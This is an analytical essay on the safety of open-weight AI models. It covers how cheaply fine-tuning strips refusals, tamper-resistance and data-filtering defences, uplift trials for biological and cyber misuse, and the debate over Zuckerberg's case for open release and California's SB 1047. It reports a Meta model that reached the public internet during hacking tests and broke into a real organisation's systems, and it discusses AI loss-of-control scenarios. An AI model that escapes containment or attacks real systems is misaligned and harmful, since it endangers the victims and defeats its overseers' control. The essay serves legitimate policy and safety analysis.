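Because fine-tuning removes refusals so easily, some developers have tried to build models that resist it. The best-known attempt is TAR, a method from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). TAR simulates attacks during training and adjusts the model so that they fail. Its developers reported that it was the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks they tried, and that progress on the problem was "tractable".

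Independent testing has been much less encouraging. Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of tampering on each of 21 open-weight models, making 40 attempts to find the best settings. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 with special defences. All 21 reached harmfulness scores above 0.74 while keeping at least nine-tenths of their exam scores. Size did not protect the models. Under one attack, Llama 3's 70-billion-weight chat model reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version.

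TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 but badly damaged the model's performance. The defended Llama scored about 0.18 on the exam-style test before anyone attacked it, compared with about 0.45 for the ordinary version. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. A developer who released such a model would have made it safer partly by making it less capable in general.

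Some defences worked better against a weaker attack. When Hossain and colleagues limited the amount of training and made only 2% of the examples harmful, a defence called Booster cut one model's score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. That could help against the accidental damage Qi and colleagues found, where a business fine-tunes a model for innocent reasons, but someone trying to remove the refusals will use a larger share of harmful examples.

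The developers' claims differ from the independent results because people who design a defence test it against the attacks they have thought of. A review cited by Hossain and colleagues found that designers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights), while outside testers break the best defences within several hundred.

### Leaving the knowledge out

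O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Stella Biderman, who had criticised the LLaMA leaker, had the original idea. The team searched for words that might indicate biology documents that could bear on weapons, and in some versions a small AI model then reviewed the documents the search had flagged. In the strictest version they removed every flagged document, between 8% and 9% of the total. The screening used less than 1% as much computing power as the training. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on the filtered text and some on the full set.

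The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, with no measurable loss in unrelated subjects. The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text that had been filtered out. This was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier defences had withstood, and the models still did worse than the unfiltered one. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text, which quickly undid a rival defence, restored none of the missing knowledge.

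This fits the view that refusals only block access to knowledge the model still has. An attacker who removes them can use that knowledge, but an attacker working with a filtered model has to supply it. Good training material is harder to get than computing power. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, while the biology collection used, together with its companion datasets and tests, had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make, according to O'Brien and colleagues. That collection was deliberately fairly harmless. A state weapons programme could pay for more dangerous material, but it would probably have its own biologists.

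Filtering has a serious weakness. When given a relevant scientific abstract, a filtered model could answer questions about it well, so a model with a search engine might look up what it never learned. The team notes that a person could use the same search engine, which limits how much the model adds. A second defence, which scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, blocked this use of supplied text. But like every other defence the team tried, it failed when they supplied the text and also fine-tuned the model.

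Filtering's other weakness is that it seems to work only on knowledge. Other researchers who removed toxic or generally harmful text from training data found that their models were no more robust, and sometimes less. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs no special facts to be rude or to obey a criminal, whereas the details of a virus come from a small set of documents that a developer can remove. Filtering therefore leaves a model just as easy to make compliant, but is meant to leave it with little dangerous knowledge to share. The evidence comes from small models and multiple-choice questions, so filtering is promising but not yet proven as a safeguard.

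### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of filtering

Moonshot tried filtering on a much larger scale with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. It announced the model in October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company did not want its open weights to push hacking ability beyond that of existing models. It removed security-related text from the training data and security tasks from the later reinforcement learning, but kept ordinary programming.

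Moonshot also tested the model with and without the security material, which few developers do. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the test, which gives a model three attempts to exploit a recently disclosed flaw in real software such as the Linux kernel. The version with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81.0%, so removing the material doubled the failure rate. K3 had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The released version therefore gained about five times as much from its general training as it lost from the removal.

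This worked less well than the biology filter, likely for two reasons. First, Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on top of K3, so the removal applied only to the additional training, not to what K3 had already learned. Second, hacking is mostly programming, and no developer wants to sell a model that can't program. A model that can find an obscure bug in order to fix it has much of the skill needed to exploit it. Virology is easier to remove because few customers need it. Moonshot's comparison covers only the model as released, so it doesn't show how quickly someone could restore the lost skill by fine-tuning on the removed material.

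Moonshot defends the release by arguing that organisations can use the model to check their own software, especially old systems that nobody reviews. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai, another Chinese developer, delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights to do safety testing because the model had become so much better at finding and exploiting flaws. Both companies had accepted that the issue was the abilities in the weights.

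### Attacking a model before releasing it

OpenAI went furthest towards what Lermen and colleagues had asked for. Before it released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they not only removed the model's refusals but also trained it to be good at hacking exercises and, with access to a web browser, at tasks related to creating biological threats. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" risk level in both fields.

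This is much stronger evidence than a refusal rate because it measures capability after a determined attempt to raise it. OpenAI also had better tools for that attempt than almost any attacker has. But the result applies only to the methods of 2025, and the weights will still be available when better methods are developed.

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that another open model already scored about as well on most of the company's tests. This is a sound argument about the marginal risk of one release, but it is less safe as a general rule, because a series of developers who each go slightly beyond the last can reach a level that none of them would have released in one step. Moonshot's standard has a similar flaw. Moonshot justified K3.1 Pro partly by saying that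 closed models at least three months old were still better at hacking, so its limit rises whenever the closed laboratories make progress.

Meta had published nothing comparable for Llama. Dombrowski and colleagues noted in July 2025 that the company said it had assessed the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse but did not give its methods or results. As far as they could tell, it had tested its models only with the refusals in place.

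## The pandemic-virus test and the dispute over added risk

Llama's possible use in planning a biological attack came up in the Senate before anyone had published a test of it. On 13 September 2023, senators led by Chuck Schumer held a closed meeting on AI with Zuckerberg and other technology executives. In opening remarks that Meta published as *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum* (2023), Zuckerberg agreed that Congress should support both innovation and safeguards. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the non-profit Center for Humane Technology, then said that his organisation had got Llama 2 to describe how to create dangerous biological compounds. Zuckerberg replied that people could already find such instructions on the public internet, according to SiliconANGLE's *Musk says AI could ‘kill us all’ as tech luminaries attend closed-door* (2023). He accepted that open models carry risks but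 said Meta was working hard to make them safe.

People who were in the room gave differing accounts of the exchange. One senator remembered it as a rare moment when people paid attention, while Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims Left Capitol Hill Attendees* describes the audience laughing at Harris. The reports mention coaxing and prompting, so Harris's engineers may not have retrained the model. The reports also don't establish that Llama's guidance was correct, and language models of that period often made things up.

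Zuckerberg answered with an argument about marginal risk, which is fair if Llama only repeats what a search engine finds. But instructions that are online can still be hard to find, understand and tell apart from nonsense. Testing whether Llama helps with that requires comparing people who have it with people who don't.

### Seventeen people and two versions of Llama

The following month, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) described an experiment with an altered Llama 2. Most of the researchers worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) or SecureBio, a non-profit that tries to prevent pandemics. The team recruited 17 people, from beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, and asked them to find out how to obtain the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic. The team chose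 this virus because most people now have some immunity to it from its modern descendants. The researchers estimated a 95% chance that it would fail to spread, and they kept the details of the participants' conversations private.

Participants questioned two versions of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 at the same time. One was Meta's chat model, which the paper confusingly calls "Base". Another developer had fine-tuned the other, "Spicy", to answer anything, at a cost of about $200. Gopal and colleagues spent another $20 or so training it on virology papers, which made no noticeable difference. Participants could also search the web.

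The participants had to state their pretended murderous intentions openly, which a real attacker would be unlikely to do. Gopal and colleagues required this because they wanted to imitate a future model with safeguards reliable enough to refuse even disguised dangerous requests. The Llama 2 chat model could miss a disguised request but usually refused a blatant one, so blatant requests made it behave like that future model.

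Only 11 of the 17 followed this instruction closely. The chat model refused almost all the openly malicious requests, while the altered model nearly always tried to help. The researchers then checked the conversations against a private list of the information needed for each of several ways to get the virus. Nobody collected everything needed for any one method in the one to three hours allowed, though one person came very close. All but one participant found the altered model much more helpful.

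When participants had missed something, the researchers asked the altered model for it themselves and found that it could answer. They estimated that it could guide a user through the easiest route in 30 minutes if the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes, which would require a good knowledge of virology. The participants wasted a lot of time on scientific references that the models had invented.

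Gopal and colleagues wrote that current models, which included Llama 2, had arguably not reached the point where free access does more harm than good, but added, "Future models will." They proposed making developers who publish weights, or fail to protect them from theft, liable for catastrophes above a set size, even if someone else had altered the model. Developers would have to insure themselves, and insurers would charge more for models that were more capable in biology. Opponents replied that such a rule would amount to a ban, because few developers of free software could have bought insurance against catastrophe.

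### The missing internet-only group

The main criticism was that no group had worked with the internet alone. Participants might have learned just as quickly from a search engine whatever they learned from Llama. Since everyone used both models and could search the web, the experiment could not separate the effects of the two models and web search. It did show that the altered model answered questions the chat model refused, but the fine-tuning experiments on Llama 2 had already established that.

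Gopal and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They claimed only that a model gives beginners explanations, saves them searching and helps them judge quickly whether an idea would work, not that the information was unobtainable elsewhere. People may well attempt more when a task looks easier, but a control group could have measured how much easier the task became.

One of the authors conceded more in an online discussion, agreeing that the results did not show that the open models of 2023 significantly raised the risk from non-experts. The team had considered an internet-only group and decided against it. The author still defended the conclusion about future models, arguing that a language model is useful as a cheap expert who can explain an experiment, whether or not the facts are in a textbook. The author asked whether the sceptics would bet that language models would have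 practically no effect on biological research over the next three to ten years.

That is a good answer to anyone who thinks models will never help with biology, but it doesn't address two objections. Some critics argued that reading was the easy part and that a would-be attacker would fail in the laboratory. Others pointed out that a beginner can ask most laboratory questions without mentioning weapons, so a closed model would answer them too. If so, keeping weights private protects against much less than the contrast between the two Llamas suggests.

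The paper therefore gives good support to half of its conclusion, that users will be able to remove a future open model's refusals and get any information it contains. The other half was a forecast that such a model would contain enough information to help a beginner start a pandemic, and an afternoon with Llama 2 could not test that.

### Six steps for judging added risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, February 2024) set out what a complete argument would need. Its 25 authors included Joelle Pineau of Meta, Biderman, Maffulli and Narayanan, all of whom had signed Mozilla's statement in favour of openness. The paper divided the assessment of marginal risk into six steps and applied them to seven studies of misuse, including the one by Gopal and colleagues.

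| Step | What the analyst has to establish | Kapoor and colleagues' rating of the virus study |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with which resources | Clear |
| 2. Existing risk | How serious the threat is without open models | Absent |
| 3. Existing defences | What already stops attackers, and how well | Partial |
| 4. Marginal risk | What open models add, given steps 2 and 3 | Absent |
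| 5. Ease of defence | Whether society could counter the addition | Absent |
| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions the conclusion depends on | Absent |

The virus study earned its clear rating on the first step by naming the threat, an untrained individual who obtains a pandemic virus. It did not estimate how likely such a person was to succeed without an open model. It mentioned some existing obstacles, such as immunity and the small number of people with the skills, but left out controls on the sale of materials. For the fourth step, it did not compare the altered model with the internet or with closed models, which users can also trick or fine-tune. It gave no evidence that its proposal for liability and insurance would work.

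The rating for uncertainty seems harsh, because Gopal and colleagues openly rested their case on future models being better. But they did not examine how much better a model would have to be, or what else might change in the meantime.

Kapoor and colleagues found gaps in six of the seven studies, but stressed that a gap does not make a study wrong. Their steps do not always support openness. They judged that open image generators added considerable risk, because people had already used them to make sexual images of real people without consent, and defending against this looked difficult.

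The framework also shows that people in this dispute often make different comparisons. Suppose an attacker would succeed with probability *p*₁ using the internet alone, *p*₂ using the internet and a closed model, and *p*₃ using the internet and an open model. Zuckerberg's reply to Harris implies that *p*₃ − *p*₁ is close to zero. The case for withholding weights depends on *p*₃ − *p*₂, which could be small even if AI helps attackers a great deal, if closed models help them almost as much as open ones do.

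Even a small difference in people's probability of success can matter, because the expected extra harm is roughly the number of people who would try, times that difference, times the damage. A tiny difference that hardly matters for spam could matter for a pandemic, and no trial of practical size would detect it. Kapoor and colleagues ask for evidence of added risk, which is reasonable for harms that society can observe and correct, but waiting for evidence of real attacks is a bad way to assess pandemic risk. They acknowledge that their framework does not cover unforeseen dangers or weigh the benefits of a release against its risks.

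### The first controlled tests

RAND, an American research institute, ran the kind of comparison that the critics wanted. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes 12 teams of three that each spent up to seven weeks planning an imaginary biological attack. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two others also had one of two language models from summer 2023. Experts in biology and security scored every plan from 1 (hopeless) to 9 (flawless).

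Plans by the teams with a model averaged 3.30, and plans by the internet-only teams averaged 3.52. The difference of 0.22 points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up about 64% of the time if the models made no difference). None of the plans was good enough to carry out. Mouton and colleagues also noted that biological attacks are rare, making up 36 of the 209,706 terrorist attacks recorded over 50 years. The median death toll in those 36 was zero.

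With only 12 teams, though, the experiment could have missed a real effect. The published statistics imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so the models might have made plans 1.2 points worse or 0.8 points better. Differences between the teams mattered more than access to AI. An additional team, skilled at getting around the models' refusals, earned the highest score, mainly by reading scientific papers. That team's plan did not go through the full review, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

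One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to search engines. The RAND result is therefore weak evidence about an open model with its refusals removed, the case that worried Gopal and colleagues.

OpenAI ran a similar comparison with GPT-4, in which people worked alone to find the key information for a biological scenario. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes the company's conclusion that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". Critics objected to a statistical correction, a stricter standard that researchers often apply to each result when they test many outcomes at once. The correction guards against results that look impressive by luck, but it also makes a real improvement easier to miss. Walsh thought even "mild uplift" might overstate the danger, because participants only gathered information and did not make anything.

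Meta ran its own uplift tests for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that teams of two had six hours to plan a chemical or biological attack, some with only the internet and others with Llama as well. Meta found no significant uplift. In a separate hacking test, 62 employees attempted one challenge with only the internet and then a different one with Llama's help. Meta again found no significant improvement, although the order should have favoured Llama because people had already practised before using it.

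In June 2023, the senators had asked whether Meta assessed misuse before a release, and these tests showed that it did. But Meta reported the biological result without the scores, so readers cannot work out how large an effect the test would have missed. If, as Dombrowski and colleagues believed, Meta left the model's refusals in place during the test, the result is also poor evidence of what a Llama altered to remove them could do.

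*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review from December 2024, found no significant increase in risk in any study that compared a language model with the internet. An earlier classroom exercise, in which students got worrying answers from chatbots, did not include that comparison. The evidence published by the end of 2024 therefore favoured Zuckerberg's side of the exchange with Harris, but it covered only the models of 2023 and 2024, and the tests were too small to rule out a moderate effect.

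### The NTIA's recommendation

The US government reached a similar judgement on 30 July 2024. President Biden's executive order on AI had told the Commerce Department to report on open models, and one of the department's agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), wrote the report. In its fact sheet, NTIA (2024) advised the government not to restrict the weights of "currently available systems". According to Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency used a marginal-risk analysis, which looked at the risks of open weights and set aside those of AI in general.

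NTIA had considered restricting weights, monitoring them, or simply promoting openness, and it chose monitoring. It wanted the government to collect and evaluate evidence on the risks, then act on the results, which could mean limiting access to some future model. It admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks.

In 2024, supporters of open release could fairly cite the report against a ban. It is poor support for publishing any particular model in 2026, because NTIA itself wrote that the report offered "relatively little insight" into future releases. Its advice to wait for evidence also depended on somebody monitoring the risk, and without that monitoring, following the advice would mean allowing every model to be published.

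### What novices could do with the models of 2025

Two more studies with internet-only control groups appeared in February 2026. They tested models of roughly the same generation from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but their results support different conclusions.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 people with little biological experience worked on difficult biology problems on a computer. They were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with the internet alone (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had taken four of the tests without AI, and the novices with AI outscored them on three. The models often scored higher still when they worked alone, which suggests that the novices did not know how to get the most out of them.

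The study has weaknesses. Ten people took the written and multiple-choice tests, switching between working with and without AI, and everyone knew which condition they were in. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time, so the comparison between them may favor the novices. But the gap between the AI and internet conditions is too large to dismiss on these grounds. It seriously weakens the argument that a model adds nothing if the facts are already online, because the control group had access to those facts and mostly could not use them.

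The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), had 153 beginners do hands-on laboratory work for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants used a harmless substitute to attempt tasks that together resemble building a virus. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

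Four of the people with AI (5.2%) finished the central sequence of three tasks, compared with five of those without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant when the analysis included everyone. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

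So few people finished that the main comparison is not very informative. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of finishing. The trial makes a dramatic improvement unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one.

The participants' experience suggests why AI helped so much less here. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because a video can show how to handle equipment. The models often recommended the wrong materials, and beginners could not tell that they were wrong. Participants who used AI more did not do better. A much smaller experiment, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had also found little difference, with one more success in the group that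 used ChatGPT.

In 2023, Amodei warned the Senate that AI might soon supply the missing knowledge for biological attacks. His warning was closer to the truth than the view that models would remain a clumsy search engine. Zhang and colleagues mention that in its own trials, with about ten people each, Anthropic found notable uplift in planning to acquire biological weapons, which contributed to its decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in 2025. But the laboratory trial provides no evidence that a novice with those models could have carried out such an attack, even though Hong and colleagues spared participants some of the hardest parts, such as setting up a laboratory and buying materials.

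The newer evidence on biology supports the safety advocates more than earlier evidence did, but it does not settle the dispute. Zuckerberg's 2023 reply no longer holds in general, because a good model helps much more than the internet alone. Critics who said that laboratory work was the real obstacle were right about beginners in 2025. Neither study provides much evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and could recognise a bad answer.

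The studies also provide little evidence about open weights, since both used closed models. In Zhang and colleagues' study, almost 90% of the participants who were asked reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This supports the objection that closed models would help an attacker too, and it reduces the difference that publishing weights makes. A closed developer can still strengthen its safeguards, as Anthropic did. The open models of late 2026 are probably at least as capable as the closed ones in these trials, and nobody can add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded.

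Better trials would help, and so would agreement on how to interpret them. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes deciding in advance what would count as material uplift. Its criteria set minimum and maximum levels of training for participants and consider only attacks that could cause at least 100 casualties. Fixing the criteria in advance would prevent each side from choosing its standard after seeing the results. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), most evaluations of open models still lack a systematic comparison with existing tools and closed models. It adds that even a good comparison on release day does not show how much harm a model can do after others have fine-tuned it.

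### Cyberattacks

The evidence on hacking has changed faster. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the added risk from open models that find software flaws as low. Attackers already had free tools for this, nobody had shown that criminals were using open models to do it, and defenders could scan their own code first. When the researchers showed faulty code to ChatGPT and Llama 2, both found the same error. The developer of a closed model would also struggle to block such requests, because criminals and security engineers ask the same question.

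Their rating assumed that defenders would keep having better tools than attackers and would invest in using them. It also concerned models that advised a person. By 2026, models could carry out attacks themselves. The open-weight Kimi K3, for example, completed a simulated break-in.

On 5 August 2026, Meta disclosed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the public internet during tests of its hacking ability and broken into a real organisation's systems. Two days later, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to ask Zuckerberg how Meta had contained the model and who had approved weaker guardrails for the tests. The incident cannot show how much risk open weights add, because the model was closed at the time and the incident was an accident with no control group. It does show that a Meta model could attack a real target without a human directing it, whereas employees in the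 Llama 3 test gained nothing measurable from the model's help.

The newer evidence therefore favours the safety advocates more clearly on cyberattacks than on biology. A hacker doesn't have to succeed at laboratory work, and can run a model repeatedly at little cost. Defenders of open release can reply that AI also helps people fix software flaws, and that many of those people can use closed models stronger than K3. That advantage protects organisations that use the models and install the fixes promptly. But a small hospital with old software may do neither, and an attacker with an open model can search for such targets without any company's permission.

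## Zuckerberg's 2024 essay for open source AI

Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, and Zuckerberg published his essay "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward" the same day. Until then Meta could defend its releases by pointing out that Llama was well behind the best closed models. The new version, with 405 billion weights, removed most of that defence. According to Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama*, Meta said the model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on some tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and fears that AI could escape human control, noted in *Llama Llama-3-405B?* that the people who compared answers for Meta still clearly preferred GPT-4o. He also answered Zuckerberg's essay point by point.

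Zuckerberg's argument has six premises:

1. The free operating system Linux started out behind the closed versions of Unix that large companies sold, and then overtook them. AI will develop in a similar way.
2. Meta does not make its money by selling access to models, so publishing one costs it little. Its rivals do sell access, which may be why they lobby against openness.
3. Most of what people fear from AI is unintentional harm, and open models are safer in this respect because more people can examine them.
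4. When someone means to do harm, what matters is whether a model helps them more than a quick internet search would.
5. If everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to check smaller bad actors.
6. Closing American models would not keep them from China, which is good at espionage, but it would keep them from startups, universities and small businesses.

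The points about Linux and revenue explain why Meta would want to publish a model, but they don't show that doing so is safe. The essay's argument that publishing is safe depends on the other four points.

### What Meta stood to gain

Zuckerberg's comparison of Llama to Linux is weak on fixing flaws, since a criminal has no reason to install a safer Llama. It is also weak on who develops the software. Volunteers and many competing companies write Linux and could carry on if any one of them left, whereas only Meta could make the next Llama. Training the 3.1 models took 39.3 million processor-hours, and nobody could have produced their equal by fine-tuning Llama 2. Zuckerberg warned developers against relying on a closed supplier that might change its model or stop serving it. Developers who built on Llama had the advantage of being able to keep their copy permanently, but they still depended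 on Meta for the next model, which Meta kept closed in April 2026.

The premise about revenue was accurate in 2024, though shareholders were nervous. CJR reported that Meta's market value had fallen by more than $200 billion that April after the company announced how much it would keep spending on AI. Casey Newton of Platformer thought the release could also hold back OpenAI by giving away what OpenAI sold. In Hyperdimensional's *Llama 3.1 and the "Path Forward"*, the policy writer Dean Ball explained Meta's strategy as turning something its main business depends on into a commodity. Ball supported the essay and saw no contradiction, because a policy can be good for both Meta and the world.

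That is fair, but it means Meta's openness lasts only as long as the business reason for it. By August 2026, Platformer was describing Meta's young cloud computing business. Protecting revenue may explain some of OpenAI's lobbying, but it does not explain the warnings from Hinton, who had already left Google.

Zuckerberg also told developers that running the largest model themselves would cost about half as much as using GPT-4o. Some hosting firms, however, charged more for the model than OpenAI charged for GPT-4o. Interconnects' *Llama 3.1 405B, Meta’s AI strategy* lists hosts' prices of $3 to $9 per million input tokens and $3 to $15 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o.

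### Harm nobody intends

Zuckerberg distinguished unintentional harm, such as a model giving bad health advice, from intentional harm, such as a criminal using a model to write malware. He counted most scenarios in which AI escapes human control as unintentional harm and associated them with science fiction.

Public scrutiny works well against bad health advice, because the model's users want it fixed. It works much less well against loss of control, because the first clear sign of the flaw could be a disaster. Mowshowitz added that some harm involves neither malice nor a mistake. If every company hands more decisions to AI because its competitors do, the result could be terrible even though each company acted sensibly. He overstated his criticism when he wrote that Zuckerberg did not even mention catastrophic risk. The essay mentions it in passing but offers no separate argument about it.

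Dustin Moskovitz described a case that fits neither of Zuckerberg's categories well, though he was not discussing the essay. In *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety* (Stratechery, 2025), he recalled once believing that nobody would give an AI a destructive goal. Then someone made ChaosGPT, a program that instructed a language model to destroy the world. He now answers, "Well, other people will." ChaosGPT did no damage because its underlying model was not capable of any. With a far stronger model, one person acting out of malice or as a bad joke could start a loss of control that well-meaning developers would never have caused.

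On deliberate harm, Zuckerberg repeats the comparison with search engines that he made in his reply to Tristan Harris. The comparison was reasonable for the models of 2024, but the biology trials published in 2026 made it outdated. It also assumes that a model only provides information, as a search engine does, and overlooks the risk that a model could carry out a break-in rather than just explain how one works.

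Jeffrey Ladish, whose team at Palisade had stripped the refusals from earlier Llamas, thought attackers might switch to the new 405-billion-parameter model. Most attacks he had seen relied on GPT-4, because attackers want the best model available. He wrote that the new Llama came close enough to GPT-4 that they might now prefer it, since they could retrain it at will. He acknowledged that they might instead fine-tune GPT-4o on OpenAI's servers, but OpenAI could shut that down. Joshua Saxe of Meta replied that the company had published its security tests along with the model. Mowshowitz was more than 99% sure that the model was safe enough, but he based this on what people already knew about models of that strength, not on Meta's tests. He thought those tests would have missed a danger unless the testers had a version without refusals.

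### Can large institutions check small attackers?

Zuckerberg based the idea of checking bad actors on Meta's work against abuse on its social networks, and the idea works well for spam. Meta can filter every message, and more computing power improves the filter. The filter doesn't have to be perfect, because stopping 99% of a million scam messages prevents roughly 99% of the damage.

If a single successful attack would be catastrophic, defenders have to stop every attempt. Suppose they have a 99% chance of stopping each one, and the attempts are independent. Their chance of stopping all of 100 attempts is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, similarly told Time that offence "needs only to get lucky once", and that a virus can kill within days while a treatment may take years to deploy. More computing power might speed up vaccine design, but factories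 still have to make the vaccine and people have to receive it.

Hacking falls somewhere in between. A large software company can run a thousand copies of a model on its own code for every copy an attacker runs, but a small hospital can't.

Mowshowitz thought even the example of spam worked against Zuckerberg. Meta beats spammers partly because it has better tools than they do, and publishing its best model gives up that advantage. Zuckerberg could answer that Meta would still have far more machines and data about abuse, which may well be enough for spam. But he was claiming that defenders are safer when both sides have equal models, and this reply shows only that some defenders could cope.

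The argument also depends on large institutions being benevolent. "Not all 'large actors' are benevolent," Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Time. He expected the most authoritarian states to repurpose models like Llama to hold on to power. Chaudhry, who is originally from Pakistan, also pointed out that countries with young institutions and little money are much more exposed to AI-powered cyberattacks and disinformation. A government with few advanced chips can't outcompute a well-funded gang in another country.

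Ben Thompson of Stratechery suggested to Moskovitz that competing AIs might keep one another in check. Moskovitz also expects many competing systems, "if we survive". He therefore accepts much of Zuckerberg's picture of the future but does not treat it as a safeguard. Moskovitz is not neutral, since he chairs Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and is an observer on Anthropic's board.

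### Keeping models from China

By July 2024, lobbyists in Washington were arguing over whether China could turn Llama into a weapon, according to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024). Zuckerberg replied that China would get the leading models anyway, because they fit on a thumb drive and most technology companies are bad at guarding them. Miotti summed up his argument as admitting that hostile states can easily steal AI and then proposing "to just give it to them for free".

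Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought releasing this particular model was beneficial, but he did not accept that theft and publication have the same effect. A thief keeps a stolen model private, whereas publication gives it to everyone, including criminals who could never have stolen it. He also thought weights were easier to protect than code or research ideas because they take up so much space. At two bytes each, 405 billion weights fill 810 gigabytes, and a company can monitor its network for outgoing transfers that large.

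Zuckerberg was right that the laboratories' security was poor, and Mowshowitz agreed. Zuckerberg concluded that the drawbacks of secrecy outweighed its benefits. Mowshowitz drew the opposite conclusion: if rivals will steal whatever American companies build, they will get a dangerous model soon after it exists, so this has to be prevented before anyone trains it.

He also claimed that openness would help the United States stay ahead, because more people would build on American models and improve them. This is the weakest part of the essay. Linux is a great success, as Mowshowitz pointed out, but nobody maintains it to give America a lead in operating systems. Open releases also help Chinese developers. Ball, who praised the release, wrote that the whole AI community, including China's, now had a world-class model. Chinese developers could also read the long paper Ball admired, in which Meta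 explained how it had trained the model. He cited the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's guess that the paper alone had advanced open AI by three to nine months.

### The fight over SB 1047

Musk, Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey, and many venture capitalists praised the essay, according to Time. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, recommended it as a good summary of the case for an open AI ecosystem. Time also called it "a deft political move", because legislators were considering bills that would have limited what Meta could publish. One was the ENFORCE Act in Congress, which concerned AI exports. The more immediate one was California's SB 1047, by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener.

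The state senate had passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May. The version the legislature approved in August covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, keep the ability to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules.

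The bill would not have covered Llama 3.1. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so training 405 billion weights on 15.6 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the bill's threshold. Mowshowitz expected the largest version of Llama 4 to be the first Llama model the bill covered.

The hard part for open-weight developers was that the duty of reasonable care also covered copies altered by other people. The original developer remained responsible for an altered copy unless whoever altered it spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. Palisade had spent $2.50 to remove the refusals from a large Llama 3 model. Meta would therefore have had to test a large future model with the changes an attacker could make, then decide whether it was still safe to publish. Safety researchers had been asking for this since 2023.

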